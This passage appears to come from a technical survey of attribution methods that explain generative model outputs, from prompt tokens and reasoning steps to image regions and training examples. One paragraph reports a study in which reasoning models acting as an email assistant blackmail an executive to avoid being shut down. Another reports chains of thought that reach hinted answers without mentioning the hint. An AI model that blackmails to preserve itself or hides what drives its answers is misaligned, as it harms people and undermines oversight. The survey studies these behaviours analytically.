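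Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summaries and answers to questions, using three older models. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each input first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output score fell. MExGen's linear method did better than PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software, in all five comparisons, but its advantage varied greatly. On one set of news summaries, with a small model, the linear method scored 14.7 and PartitionSHAP 10.7. On another set, with a model of 20 billion parameters, they scored 31.7 and 30.7. Removing one part at a time was better than PartitionSHAP for the small summarisation model but worse for the large one.

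The paper recommends using log probabilities where they are available, because the resulting scores held up best under different measures of the output. However, the 88 machine learning practitioners in its user study judged explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on log probabilities. The paper suggests that having access only to a model's text may therefore be no disadvantage in some cases. But people who see only an article, a summary and some highlighted phrases can judge how plausible an explanation is; they cannot observe what produced the summary. The paper acknowledges that its study measured perception.

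In the version later published under the same title, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that MExGen's explanations were also more faithful than models' self-explanations. This fits the evidence in the previous section, although the comparison covers only summaries and questions about a supplied text.

gSMILE also needs only text. It measures the distance between two responses as the least total movement, in a space of word vectors, that would turn the words of one into the words of the other. It then fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, to predict this distance from which words of the prompt were changed. Like the other distances described earlier, this one shows that a word matters but not what it changes.

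Random variation between responses is also a problem for gSMILE. It discards altered prompts whose responses do not differ significantly from the original response, and it tests significance by shuffling the word vectors of the two responses. This tests whether the two responses use different words, so two responses sampled from the same prompt could also differ significantly. Discarding the prompts that fail the test also removes evidence that some words don't matter.

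Dehghani and colleagues report that gSMILE is reliable, but several of their measures don't support this. Their accuracy measure compares the scores with keywords they chose themselves, so it mostly measures plausibility. Their faithfulness measure is the correlation, across three models, between this accuracy and the models' published benchmark results. One version of this correlation is 0.994, but with only three points, one at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time under the usual test. Even a perfect correlation would show only that better models emphasise the expected keywords, not that the scores match the causes of the responses.

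The stability results are more informative. When the researchers added one irrelevant token to the end of a prompt and recomputed the scores, the old and new sets of important words overlapped by 0.44 to 0.62, where 1 means identical. So an irrelevant edit often changed the explanation. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies the same procedure to image-editing instructions, such as a request to make it snow, and measures changes in the picture.

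### Sharing out a single total

DeltaTrace first scores the original response twice, once with the real prompt and once with every token under study replaced by an end-of-text marker. The difference between the two log probabilities is the total it divides among those tokens. In the example with two sentences about employment, replacing both shows the full drop of 4, which removing either one alone would not.

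To divide the total, DeltaTrace follows the change backwards through the network's calculations. Ordinary derivatives are unsuitable because they describe very small changes, and replacing words causes large ones. Suppose one step in the network multiplies two numbers, which are 2 and 1 for the masked prompt and 4 and 3 for the real one. The product rises by 10, from 2 to 12, but derivatives taken at the real prompt predict a rise of 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 14. DeltaTrace instead uses each number's average across the two runs. The first number's share is its change times the average of the second number, 2 × 2 = 4, and the second number's share is 2 × 3 = 6. These shares add up to the actual rise of 10.

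Similar rules for the other operations preserve the total at every step, so the tokens' final scores sum to the measured difference. A user can score a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens. A positive score means that the token made the response more likely, and a negative score means that it made the response less likely. How the total is divided among the tokens depends on the rules. Splitting a product's change equally between its factors is a reasonable convention, but comparing the two runs of the model doesn't prove that it's right. The method also requires full access to the network.

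Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. Some required the model to retrieve numbers hidden in a long text, so the researchers knew which sentences it needed. Using Qwen3-8B, they measured how much of this evidence was among the top-scoring 10% of tokens. When the model had to retrieve two values, DeltaTrace found 78% of the evidence, compared with 53% for FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. When the model had to answer eight separate queries, DeltaTrace found only 14% and FlashTrace 8%. On a set of questions that require combining facts, DeltaTrace ranked all the supporting facts highly enough in 85.4% of examples, compared with 87.5% for another method.

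The researchers also masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the response's probability fell. DeltaTrace did best of the seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. The test uses the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores, which probably helps DeltaTrace. As with the underscores in the headline study, some of the measured effect may come from the markers rather than the missing words.

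DeltaTrace, ContextCite and the probabilistic score all keep the response fixed, so they leave out any influence that a word in the prompt has by changing what the model writes earlier in its response.

### The impossibility theorem

A feature-attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's average output. It is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim showed that having both properties limits what one can learn from a method's scores, even though completeness makes the scores look more trustworthy.

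The theorem concerns questions about how a model would respond if a feature changed, such as whether increasing the feature would raise the output. It applies to any sufficiently flexible class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. If a method is complete and linear, no rule that answers such a question from the scores alone can beat random guessing in the worst case. The rule's accuracy when the true answer is "yes" and its accuracy when the true answer is "no", each measured on the least favourable model, add up to at most 1, which is also the total for a coin toss.

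A model with one feature shows why. Suppose that two banks' models give these probabilities of refusal, and that all five lengths of employment are equally common:

| Years of employment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both models refuse 40% of people on average, and both give an applicant with three years of employment a 60% chance of refusal. Employment is the only feature, so a complete method must give it a score of 0.2 under both models. With one more year of employment, the chance of refusal rises to 80% under model A but falls to 20% under model B, so nobody can tell from the score whether the applicant should wait a year. Linearity allows a similar construction when there are many features.

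The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input. DeltaTrace is complete, and its rules for adding quantities appear to make it linear too, so the theorem probably applies to it, with the masked prompt as the baseline. LIME, ContextCite, gSMILE and MExGen's linear method are not complete, because the scores from a fitted model need not add up to the measured difference. The probabilistic score isn't complete either, as the repeated debt figure shows. The theorem doesn't cover these methods, but they may still be unreliable for predicting how the model would respond to an untested change.

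The theorem describes the worst case, and scores could be informative about a more restricted class of models that behave more regularly than models A and B. Trained language models may belong to such a class, but someone would have to show this, and the sensitivity to formatting and small edits described earlier makes it hard to assume. The problem also remains for words, although they don't increase or decrease by small amounts as years do, because a score computed by deleting "old" doesn't determine what the model would write if the prompt said "elderly" or "young".

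Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For the loan applicant, this means changing the length of employment in the prompt from three years to four and measuring how often the model refuses. If the prompt states the length of employment twice, the test has to change both mentions. When the prompt is long, attribution scores can still help choose which changes to test first.

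## Following influence through the steps of generation

Keeping the response fixed can hide a phrase's influence completely. Suppose the bank's model writes one step of reasoning before its decision. The model writes step A, "The income may not last", with probability 0.9 if the prompt mentions the applicant's short employment record and 0.1 if it doesn't. The decision depends only on this step. The model refuses the loan with probability 0.95 after A and 0.05 after any other step.

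Now take a refusal that contains step A, delete the employment record from the prompt and score the refusal again, leaving the step in place. Its probability is still 0.95, so the record scores zero. If the model writes the step afresh each time, the probability of refusal is

- with the record: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86;
- without it: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The direct influence of a phrase is its effect on later text when everything in between stays fixed. Its total influence also includes the effects that pass through the text in between. Here the direct influence is zero and the total influence is 72 percentage points.

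Scoring the whole response, including the reasoning, doesn't solve the problem. The record makes "step A, then refusal" nine times as probable, so its score is log 9, or about 2.2. But the record would get the same score if step A had no effect on the decision. Rerunning the prompt without the record gives its total influence but doesn't show which step that influence passed through.

### Attribution graphs over the generated text

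Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, estimate total influence by combining direct scores, without generating new text. (Researchers also use the term "attribution graph" for graphs of features inside the network, which are a different method.) Their procedure, called CAGE, usually works on whole sentences:

1. Use an existing attribution method to score each generated sentence against every earlier sentence, in both the prompt and the response.
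2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide each generated sentence's scores by their sum, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
3. Multiply the shares along every path from a prompt sentence to the sentence of interest, and add up the paths.

If A is the table of shares and I the identity matrix, the total influence of every sentence on every later one is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on. For example, suppose the employment record has a share of 0.75 in step A and the applicant's debt has 0.25. Step A has a share of 0.8 in the decision, and the debt has a direct share of 0.2. The debt's total share in the decision is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the record's is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, even though its direct share is 0.

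This arithmetic can mislead in several ways. If a sentence about a guarantor made refusal less likely, it gets zero because the method discards negative scores. The shares add up to 1 even if the model refuses nearly everyone regardless of the prompt. Influence also doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. An instruction to write formally may account for much of the wording of step A, so the graph attributes part of the decision to that instruction, although the formality may not have affected the decision. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. They keep the first two rules because the totals could otherwise grow without limit or change sign from step to step.

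They tested the graph with five scoring methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems, so they knew which sentences the answer needed. They measured coverage, the proportion of needed sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. The graph raised coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average.

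However, this measure is easy to satisfy. In the paper's worked example, needed and irrelevant sentences alternate. With three needed sentences and two irrelevant ones, an explanation that scores all five equally gives each 0.2. That is within the accepted range of 0.17 to 0.5, so the explanation has perfect coverage even though it doesn't distinguish needed sentences from irrelevant ones. Combining paths may spread attribution more evenly, and that alone could account for part of the gain. On the larger Qwen model, integrated gradients had the highest coverage, 0.58, and gained nothing from the graph.

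The other test removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The graph did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the set of results, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. This is good evidence that the graph improves on direct scores, but the test does not show what the model would have written without the removed sentences.

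### Replacing a step and generating the rest again

Resampling lets the model write something else:

1. Cut the response just before a chosen sentence.
2. Have the model continue from there many times, and record the final answers.
3. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original one.
4. Compare their answers with those from continuations that keep the original sentence.

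In the loan example, replacing step A lowers the chance of refusal from 95% to 5%. But when the prompt mentions the employment record, the model writes step A nine times out of ten, so 100 continuations provide only about ten usable replacements.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's responses at every token. At each position, they tried up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens, or $2, per response, so they analysed only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

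One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model picked the token "Mia". From then on, the continuations settled on Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Confidence was about 40% when estimated at the first token and close to 100% at the last. Some turning points were less obvious, such as an opening bracket in a mathematics problem.

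A statistical test found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% on a broad knowledge test, and none on a coin-flip puzzle. In short stories that had to end in one of two supplied ways, the figure was 7%. These percentages may be too high because, as the paper describes the calculation, each sampled continuation is weighted by its probability, even though more probable continuations are already sampled more often. If two continuations have log probabilities of −40 and −45, the first counts about 150 times as much as the second, so an estimate from 30 continuations may depend almost entirely on one or two.

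Reasoning models write much longer texts, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled by sentence. They used ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. For each problem, they analysed one correct and one incorrect response. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from each sentence means generating about 14,400 continuations per response, or some 30 million tokens if each continuation is half as long as the original response.

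Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the final answer than calculations or recalled facts. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each 6, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first.

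An older test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It ranks calculations highest and misses the importance of sentence 13, presumably because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point. Resampling includes the calculations that follow from the plan when measuring the plan's importance.

Bogdan and colleagues also estimated each sentence's direct influence by blocking all attention to it from later text and measuring how the probabilities of the existing later tokens changed. These scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.20 with the resampling scores, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention takes less compute, but the correlation is too low for it to replace resampling, even allowing for noise in the resampling scores and for some expected disagreement because resampling measures total influence.

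### Steps that reappear, and hints that leave no trace

If one replaces step A with "The debt is high", the model may still write "The income may not last" two sentences later. Comparing the answers then understates the effect of A. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore remove a sentence's content each time it reappears, until it no longer does. They count the removals and measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never reappears.

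They applied this to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they analysed 20 responses that ended in blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival stopped reappearing after roughly one to four removals. Their absence changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes, 0.003 is about the difference between a 50% and a 54% share. The stated motive therefore seems to have had little influence on the blackmail, although Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the text may not reflect everything that happens inside the model.

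They also found that sentences that state a plan had larger effects. The method partly guarantees this result, because a continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to leave the plan out. Selecting continuations by what happens later can make a sentence look like a cause when it is only an early sign of the outcome.

When they edited the reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences from other models' reasoning also had little effect. Sentences similar in meaning to the handwritten ones, but generated by the model itself at that point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Older experiments that insert text the model did not produce at that point, such as the mistakes Tamera Lanham and colleagues added,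 may therefore underestimate how much an answer depends on the written reasoning.

Resampling can also show how a hint influences the answer when the chain of thought never mentions it. Macar and colleagues chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which adding a professor's supposed opinion made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 continuations each time.

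The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as more sentences were copied. This suggests that the hint biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall, rather than acting through a single false step. The word "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint. But all 40 chains of thought had ended in the hinted answer, and copying more of any text that leads to an answer would probably make that answer more common. Copying chains that reached the same answer without a hint would show how much of the gradual increase is due to the hint.

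### Words and regions in image diffusion

An image generator's output also develops over many steps, although it has no sentences to cut. Suppose the prompt is "an old sailor in a storm" and someone wants to know which part of the picture came from "storm".

Raphael Tang and colleagues introduced DAAM, a popular method, in *What the DAAM* (2022). Stable Diffusion's denoising network contains cross-attention layers, which calculate how much each region of the developing image draws from each token of the prompt. DAAM enlarges the maps of these weights to the size of the image and adds them up over layers and denoising steps to produce a heat map for each word.

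The map for "storm" shows where the network drew on that word's vector, which is often where the storm appears. It doesn't show how the image would change without the word. A word's vector can also carry information about other words, because the text encoder processes the prompt as a whole. The vector for "sailor" can carry information about "old", so a bright region on its map may partly reflect the sailor's age.

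Xianghao Kong and colleagues, in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023), instead measure how much a word changes the network's predictions. They add noise to a finished image and have the network predict that noise twice, once with the full prompt and once without the word. The score for pixel j is

i_j = ½ ∫ E[ ( ε̂_j(x_α | prompt) − ε̂_j(x_α | prompt without the word) )² ] dα

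where x_α is the noisy image, α the logarithm of its signal-to-noise ratio, and ε̂_j the predicted noise at that pixel. E averages over random draws of noise, and the integral covers all noise levels. For an ideal denoiser, adding up the pixel scores and averaging over many images and prompts gives the conditional mutual information, which is the information the word provides about the image beyond what the rest of the prompt provides.

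A word therefore scores close to zero if the rest of the prompt implies it. In "a sailor on a ship at sea", the network may predict the noise almost as well without "sea", even if the picture is mostly water. The probabilistic score for text is likewise close to zero for the repeated debt figure.

The calculation also starts from the finished image, so it measures direct influence on noisy versions of that image. Estimating total influence requires generating the picture again without "storm", preferably from the same starting noise. If a word matters in the earliest steps, removing it can change the whole composition, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison may then reveal little about the storm.

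### Attribution at each step of a text diffusion model

Text diffusion models fill in masked words over many steps, often not from left to right. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, attribute the output to the prompt separately at each step and layer. Their method, DLIG, first records the activations with the prompt present, then again with the prompt masked. It applies integrated gradients along the straight line between the two sets of activations. The scores add up to the difference the prompt makes to the log probability of the chosen words, which by default are the words filled in so far. (Two of the three experiments use a rescaled version of this log probability.)

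When DLIG masks the prompt, it keeps the words already filled in, so it has the weakness of the loan example at each step. If the prompt determined the first few words and those words determined the rest, later steps may show little influence from the prompt. By default, DLIG also scores words that the model can already see in its input. DLIG is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem applies to it.

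Aswal and Hudelot tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model, using 64 denoising steps. One task was to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The model answered 91% of questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 36% when it was no. Both answers relied on the prompt at the same average depth in the network, layer 7.0, but the model was more confident from the start when it answered yes.

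Another task gave the model invented facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus" and asked a question that required linking several of them. The relevant facts' share of attribution exceeded chance by 15.0 percentage points for right answers and by nearly as much, 13.8 points, for wrong ones. The paper concludes that the errors came from how the model used the facts, not from a focus on irrelevant ones. However, the comparison included only 69 wrong answers and excluded another 145 failed outputs, which named the wrong subject or an option the question had not offered.

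The third task was to fill in the middle sentence of a five-sentence story. The model drew on text from both sides of the gap, slightly more from the left. The paper states that reliance on this context grew late in denoising. In its figures, average attribution to the context did rise late, from 59 about two-thirds of the way through to 64 at the end, but it was 102 at the first step. The early averages come from far fewer stories, so comparisons with them are uncertain.

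Aswal and Hudelot recommend DLIG as a low-compute first check before experiments that change the model's internal states. This use is sensible because the scores measure only how sensitive the output is to the prompt at a given step.

### When the steps are vectors

Resampling a chain of thought requires steps that people can read, replace and compare. In latent reasoning, some or all of those steps are vectors. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a well-known example, Coconut, in 2024. During its latent steps, Coconut feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of picking a token. The researchers trained it by gradually replacing written reasoning steps with vectors. It did better than written reasoning on puzzles about invented facts, which the researchers had created for the study, but worse on school mathematics problems.

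Jonas Geiping and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with a 3.5-billion-parameter model that still writes ordinary tokens but runs the same block of layers repeatedly before each one. More repetitions give the model more computation without making the text longer. Researchers can still resample a written chain of thought from such a model, but the text doesn't show the repeated computation behind each token.

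With Coconut, the loss is greater. If step A is a vector, nobody can read "The income may not last" in it. Running the model again doesn't produce alternatives either, because the latent steps involve no random choice, so the same prompt always gives the same vectors. A researcher can replace a vector with one from another prompt, but has no easy way to tell whether the model would ever have produced it at that point. The contrast between handwritten and generated sentences suggests that such replacements could give misleading results.

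Hao and colleagues tried to decode the vectors by making Coconut return to words after a few latent steps and examining the probabilities of what it might write next. Several possible next facts often had substantial probability, which they interpret as the vector holding several lines of reasoning at once. But a model that reasons in words also gives probabilities to several next tokens before it picks one, so these probabilities alone don't show that Coconut was developing the alternatives in parallel.

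Researchers can also apply the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it favours. Zhenyi Shen and colleagues (2025) did this with CODI, a related latent reasoning model, and could often read the intermediate results of arithmetic problems. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) checked whether intermediate results appeared before final ones as the repetitions went on in Geiping's model, and found little evidence of this. What they could decode also depended on the layer and the decoding method. Arithmetic is easier to decode because the researcher knows which numbers to look for. With a loan refusal, the researcher may not know what to look for, and even a readable phrase about employment would not show that the decision depended on it.

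## Tracing an output to training examples

Every output also depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to fit a set of examples. A novelist who finds that a model writes stories much like hers may want to know whether training on her book is the reason. An engineer may want to find the training document that led a model to make a false statement.

Training data attribution measures how much the probability of an output would have changed if the developers had left out one example and trained the model again. Suppose a model gives a story about a drowned sailor a log probability of −180, and a model trained without a particular novel gives it −183. Including the novel then made the story e³, or about 20, times as probable. Measuring this directly takes a new training run for every example, so researchers usually estimate it.

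### Influence functions

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise the average loss over n examples. For a language model, the loss on an example is minus the log probability of its text. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its rates of change with respect to each parameter.

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought a classical statistical estimate, the influence function, to deep learning in 2017. The derivation has three steps:

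1. Lower the weight of example k in the average loss gradually from 1/n to zero, instead of deleting the example at once.
2. Work out how the best parameters respond. At the minimum, the pulls of all the examples balance. When example k pulls less, the parameters move until the rest balance again.
3. Multiply this movement by the gradient of the output's log probability.

The result is

change in log p(y) ≈ (1/n) × ∇log p(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

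where y is the output, ∇ℓₖ is the gradient of the loss on example k, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for every parameter, and its entries give how fast each part of the loss gradient changes as each parameter changes. It therefore measures how sharply the loss curves. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the parameters in place, and removing one example moves them very little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this.

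The formula works well for a model with a single parameter, the probability that a story is sad. If 70 of its 100 training stories are sad, training sets the parameter to 0.7. The gradient of the log probability of "sad" is 1/0.7 = 1.43. The loss gradient of a sad training story is −1.43, and the Hessian is 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76. Removing one sad story should therefore change the log probability by

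(1/100) × 1.43 × (1/4.76) × (−1.43) = −0.0043.

Retraining on the other 99 stories gives a probability of 69/99, and the log probability does fall by 0.0043.

### What changes in a large network

The estimate is accurate here because the loss has one minimum, training reached it, and removing one story in a hundred is a small change. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain why the first two conditions usually fail in neural networks. Developers rarely train a network to a minimum, and its loss is often flat in some directions and curved downwards in others. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Adding a small constant to the curvature solves this, but the formula then estimates something slightly different from the effect of leaving an example out.

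The Hessian is also far too large to compute in full, since a model with 100 million parameters has one with 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers use several approximations:

- **No curvature.** TracIn and similar methods leave out the Hessian and simply compare the two gradients.
- **Products of gradients.** TrackStar shortens the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their parts vary together.
- **Two small tables per layer.** K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate each layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million.

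TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, approximates a network's output as a linear function of its parameters. It was designed for classifiers and uses the gradients of the log odds of the correct answer. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which can shorten it from 36 million numbers to about 33,000 while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to one another. It replaces the Hessian with products of these shortened gradients, and gives less weight to examples where the model already assigns the correct answer a high probability. Averaging the scores over several trained models makes them more reliable.

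These shortcuts make it feasible to trace the outputs of very large models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that LoRIF, which stores shortened gradients in an even more compact form, has scaled to models with 70 billion parameters.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids the influence formula. It briefly trains one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the copies. The method therefore measures how training on the output affects the examples, rather than the reverse, which is reasonable because the influence formula treats their gradients symmetrically. But a ranking by absolute difference doesn't show whether an example made the output more or less likely.

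### Checking the estimates against retrained models

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, for example by leaving out a different 1% each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the output of interest.
3. Predict each of these losses by adding up the attribution scores of the examples left out or kept.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual losses.

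A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The test checks the combined effect of many examples, so a high score is only indirect evidence about any one of them.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained nearly perfect scores by computing each example's influence exactly. The method works backwards through every update of the training run to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have altered the final output. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum of the loss, and it doesn't invert the Hessian. Each output requires a separate calculation, which takes three to five times as long as training the model.

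In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share this computation across many outputs. One backward pass can measure the influence of training examples on a weighted combination of outputs. Their method, SPELL, uses a small number of these passes to estimate the influences on 500 separate outputs.

| Language model | Method | LDS with 1% of the data removed |
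|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | TRAK and EK-FAC | No better than guessing |
| 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories | MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.995 |
| 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories | SPELL, 100 passes | 0.55 |
| 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories | SPELL, 50 passes | 0.39 |

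Both studies apply attribution only to the fine-tuning data, which in the second was just 2,048 examples. The novelist's book would more likely be in the much larger pretraining data. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures need adjusting first. Its predictions become less accurate as a larger share of the data is removed, because they extrapolate linearly from the original training set.

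### Image generators and a surprising substitute

The probability that a diffusion model generates a particular picture is impractical to compute exactly, because it is a sum over the many sequences of noisy images that could have led to that picture. Attribution methods therefore need to differentiate some other quantity.

An obvious choice is the training loss. A common version adds noise ε to the picture and measures the squared error of the network's prediction ε̂, averaged over noise levels:

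L_simple = E[ ‖ε − ε̂‖² ]

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that a stranger choice worked better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of

L_square = E[ ‖ε̂‖² ]

which measures only the size of the predicted noise and ignores whether the prediction is right. The researchers tested both methods on how well they predicted L_simple in retrained models. The scores below are for newly generated images, with gradients computed at 100 noise levels.

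| Training images | LDS of TRAK, using L_simple | LDS of D-TRAK, using L_square |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Paintings (ArtBench-2) | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The gradient of L_simple was thus worse at predicting L_simple itself. In a separate comparison on the two-class images, a weighted form of the loss derived from a bound on the log probability scored only 0.06, although it is in theory the best-justified substitute for the log probability.

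A different test also favoured D-TRAK. The researchers removed the 1,000 training images that each method scored highest, retrained the model and regenerated the pictures from the same random seeds. On the two-class images, the median similarity to the original pictures was 0.88 after removing the images selected with D-TRAK and 0.94 after removing those selected with TRAK. Still, a correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the variation between retrained models unpredicted.

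Zheng and colleagues have no full explanation, but they suggest that the gradient of L_square preserves more information about how the parameters affect the prediction, because the gradient of L_simple is weighted by the remaining error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models. The gradient of a token's ordinary loss equals 1 − p times the gradient of its negative log odds, where p is the token's probability. If the model assigns a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the ordinary loss is only 1% as large as the gradient of the negative log odds.

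Yu and colleagues therefore used the log odds throughout and left out TRAK's weighting. They removed the documents that each version ranked highest and retrained a model on the rest. When they removed the most documents, factual accuracy fell by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% with the new version. Both results suggest that the loss gradient at the end of training poorly reflects what an example contributed earlier, before the model had learned it.

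### Treating training itself as random

Retraining on the same data usually gives a different model, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. A change after removing the novel could therefore be due to chance. Suppose the story's log probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and removing one example shifts the average by 0.001. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half this shift would take about two million independent training runs with the example and two million without it.

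*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how a training example changes the whole distribution of results across training runs, including the spread as well as the average. Suppose every model trained with a particular novel writes sad stories 70% of the time. Without the novel, half of the models write them 50% of the time and the other half 90%. The average is 70% in both cases, so a method that compares averages would give the novel no influence, even though it reduced the variation between models.

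Similarly, in a small regression experiment, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution of predictions most, by making them much more uncertain. When the LDS accounts for randomness, it averages over training runs, so it would miss much of this increase in uncertainty.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a new justification for influence functions. They prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through a long training run gives nearly the same answer as the influence formula, even if the loss has many minima. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two answers reached about 90% late in training. Their other experiments are similarly small, and none involves generated text.

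MAGIC instead removes the randomness by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the examples. It predicts what this training run would have produced with different data, just as reusing the random draws shows what this story would have been with a different prompt. This suits the novelist, whose complaint is about one released model. A developer deciding whether to include a collection of novels in the next model's training data needs the distribution of results across training runs.

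### Whether influential examples contain the relevant content

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the common expectation that the highest-scoring example for a fact is a document that states it. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then measured how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

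The best method found 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match a pronoun to "boy".

With facts, it is harder to tell whether a high-scoring training example really influenced the output. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the highest-scoring sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris alone doesn't state the fact, but it may still have helped the model give the right answer. Some high scores arose because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which favours very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

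Tracing an output is harder when many training documents state the same fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 10% of them. On the same two measures, EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

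Removing just one of the 50 documents should barely change the answer, as with a detail that a prompt states twice, so a small score for each is correct. But the documents should still rank above irrelevant ones. Yu and colleagues show that they often didn't, because the scoring averaged a few important tokens with many unimportant ones. In one setting, using the log odds and only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of these documents found from 1% to 100%.

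Because the results depend so much on the method, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over payment or copyright, it would be sensible for both sides to agree on the method before seeing the scores.

### Matching text and citations

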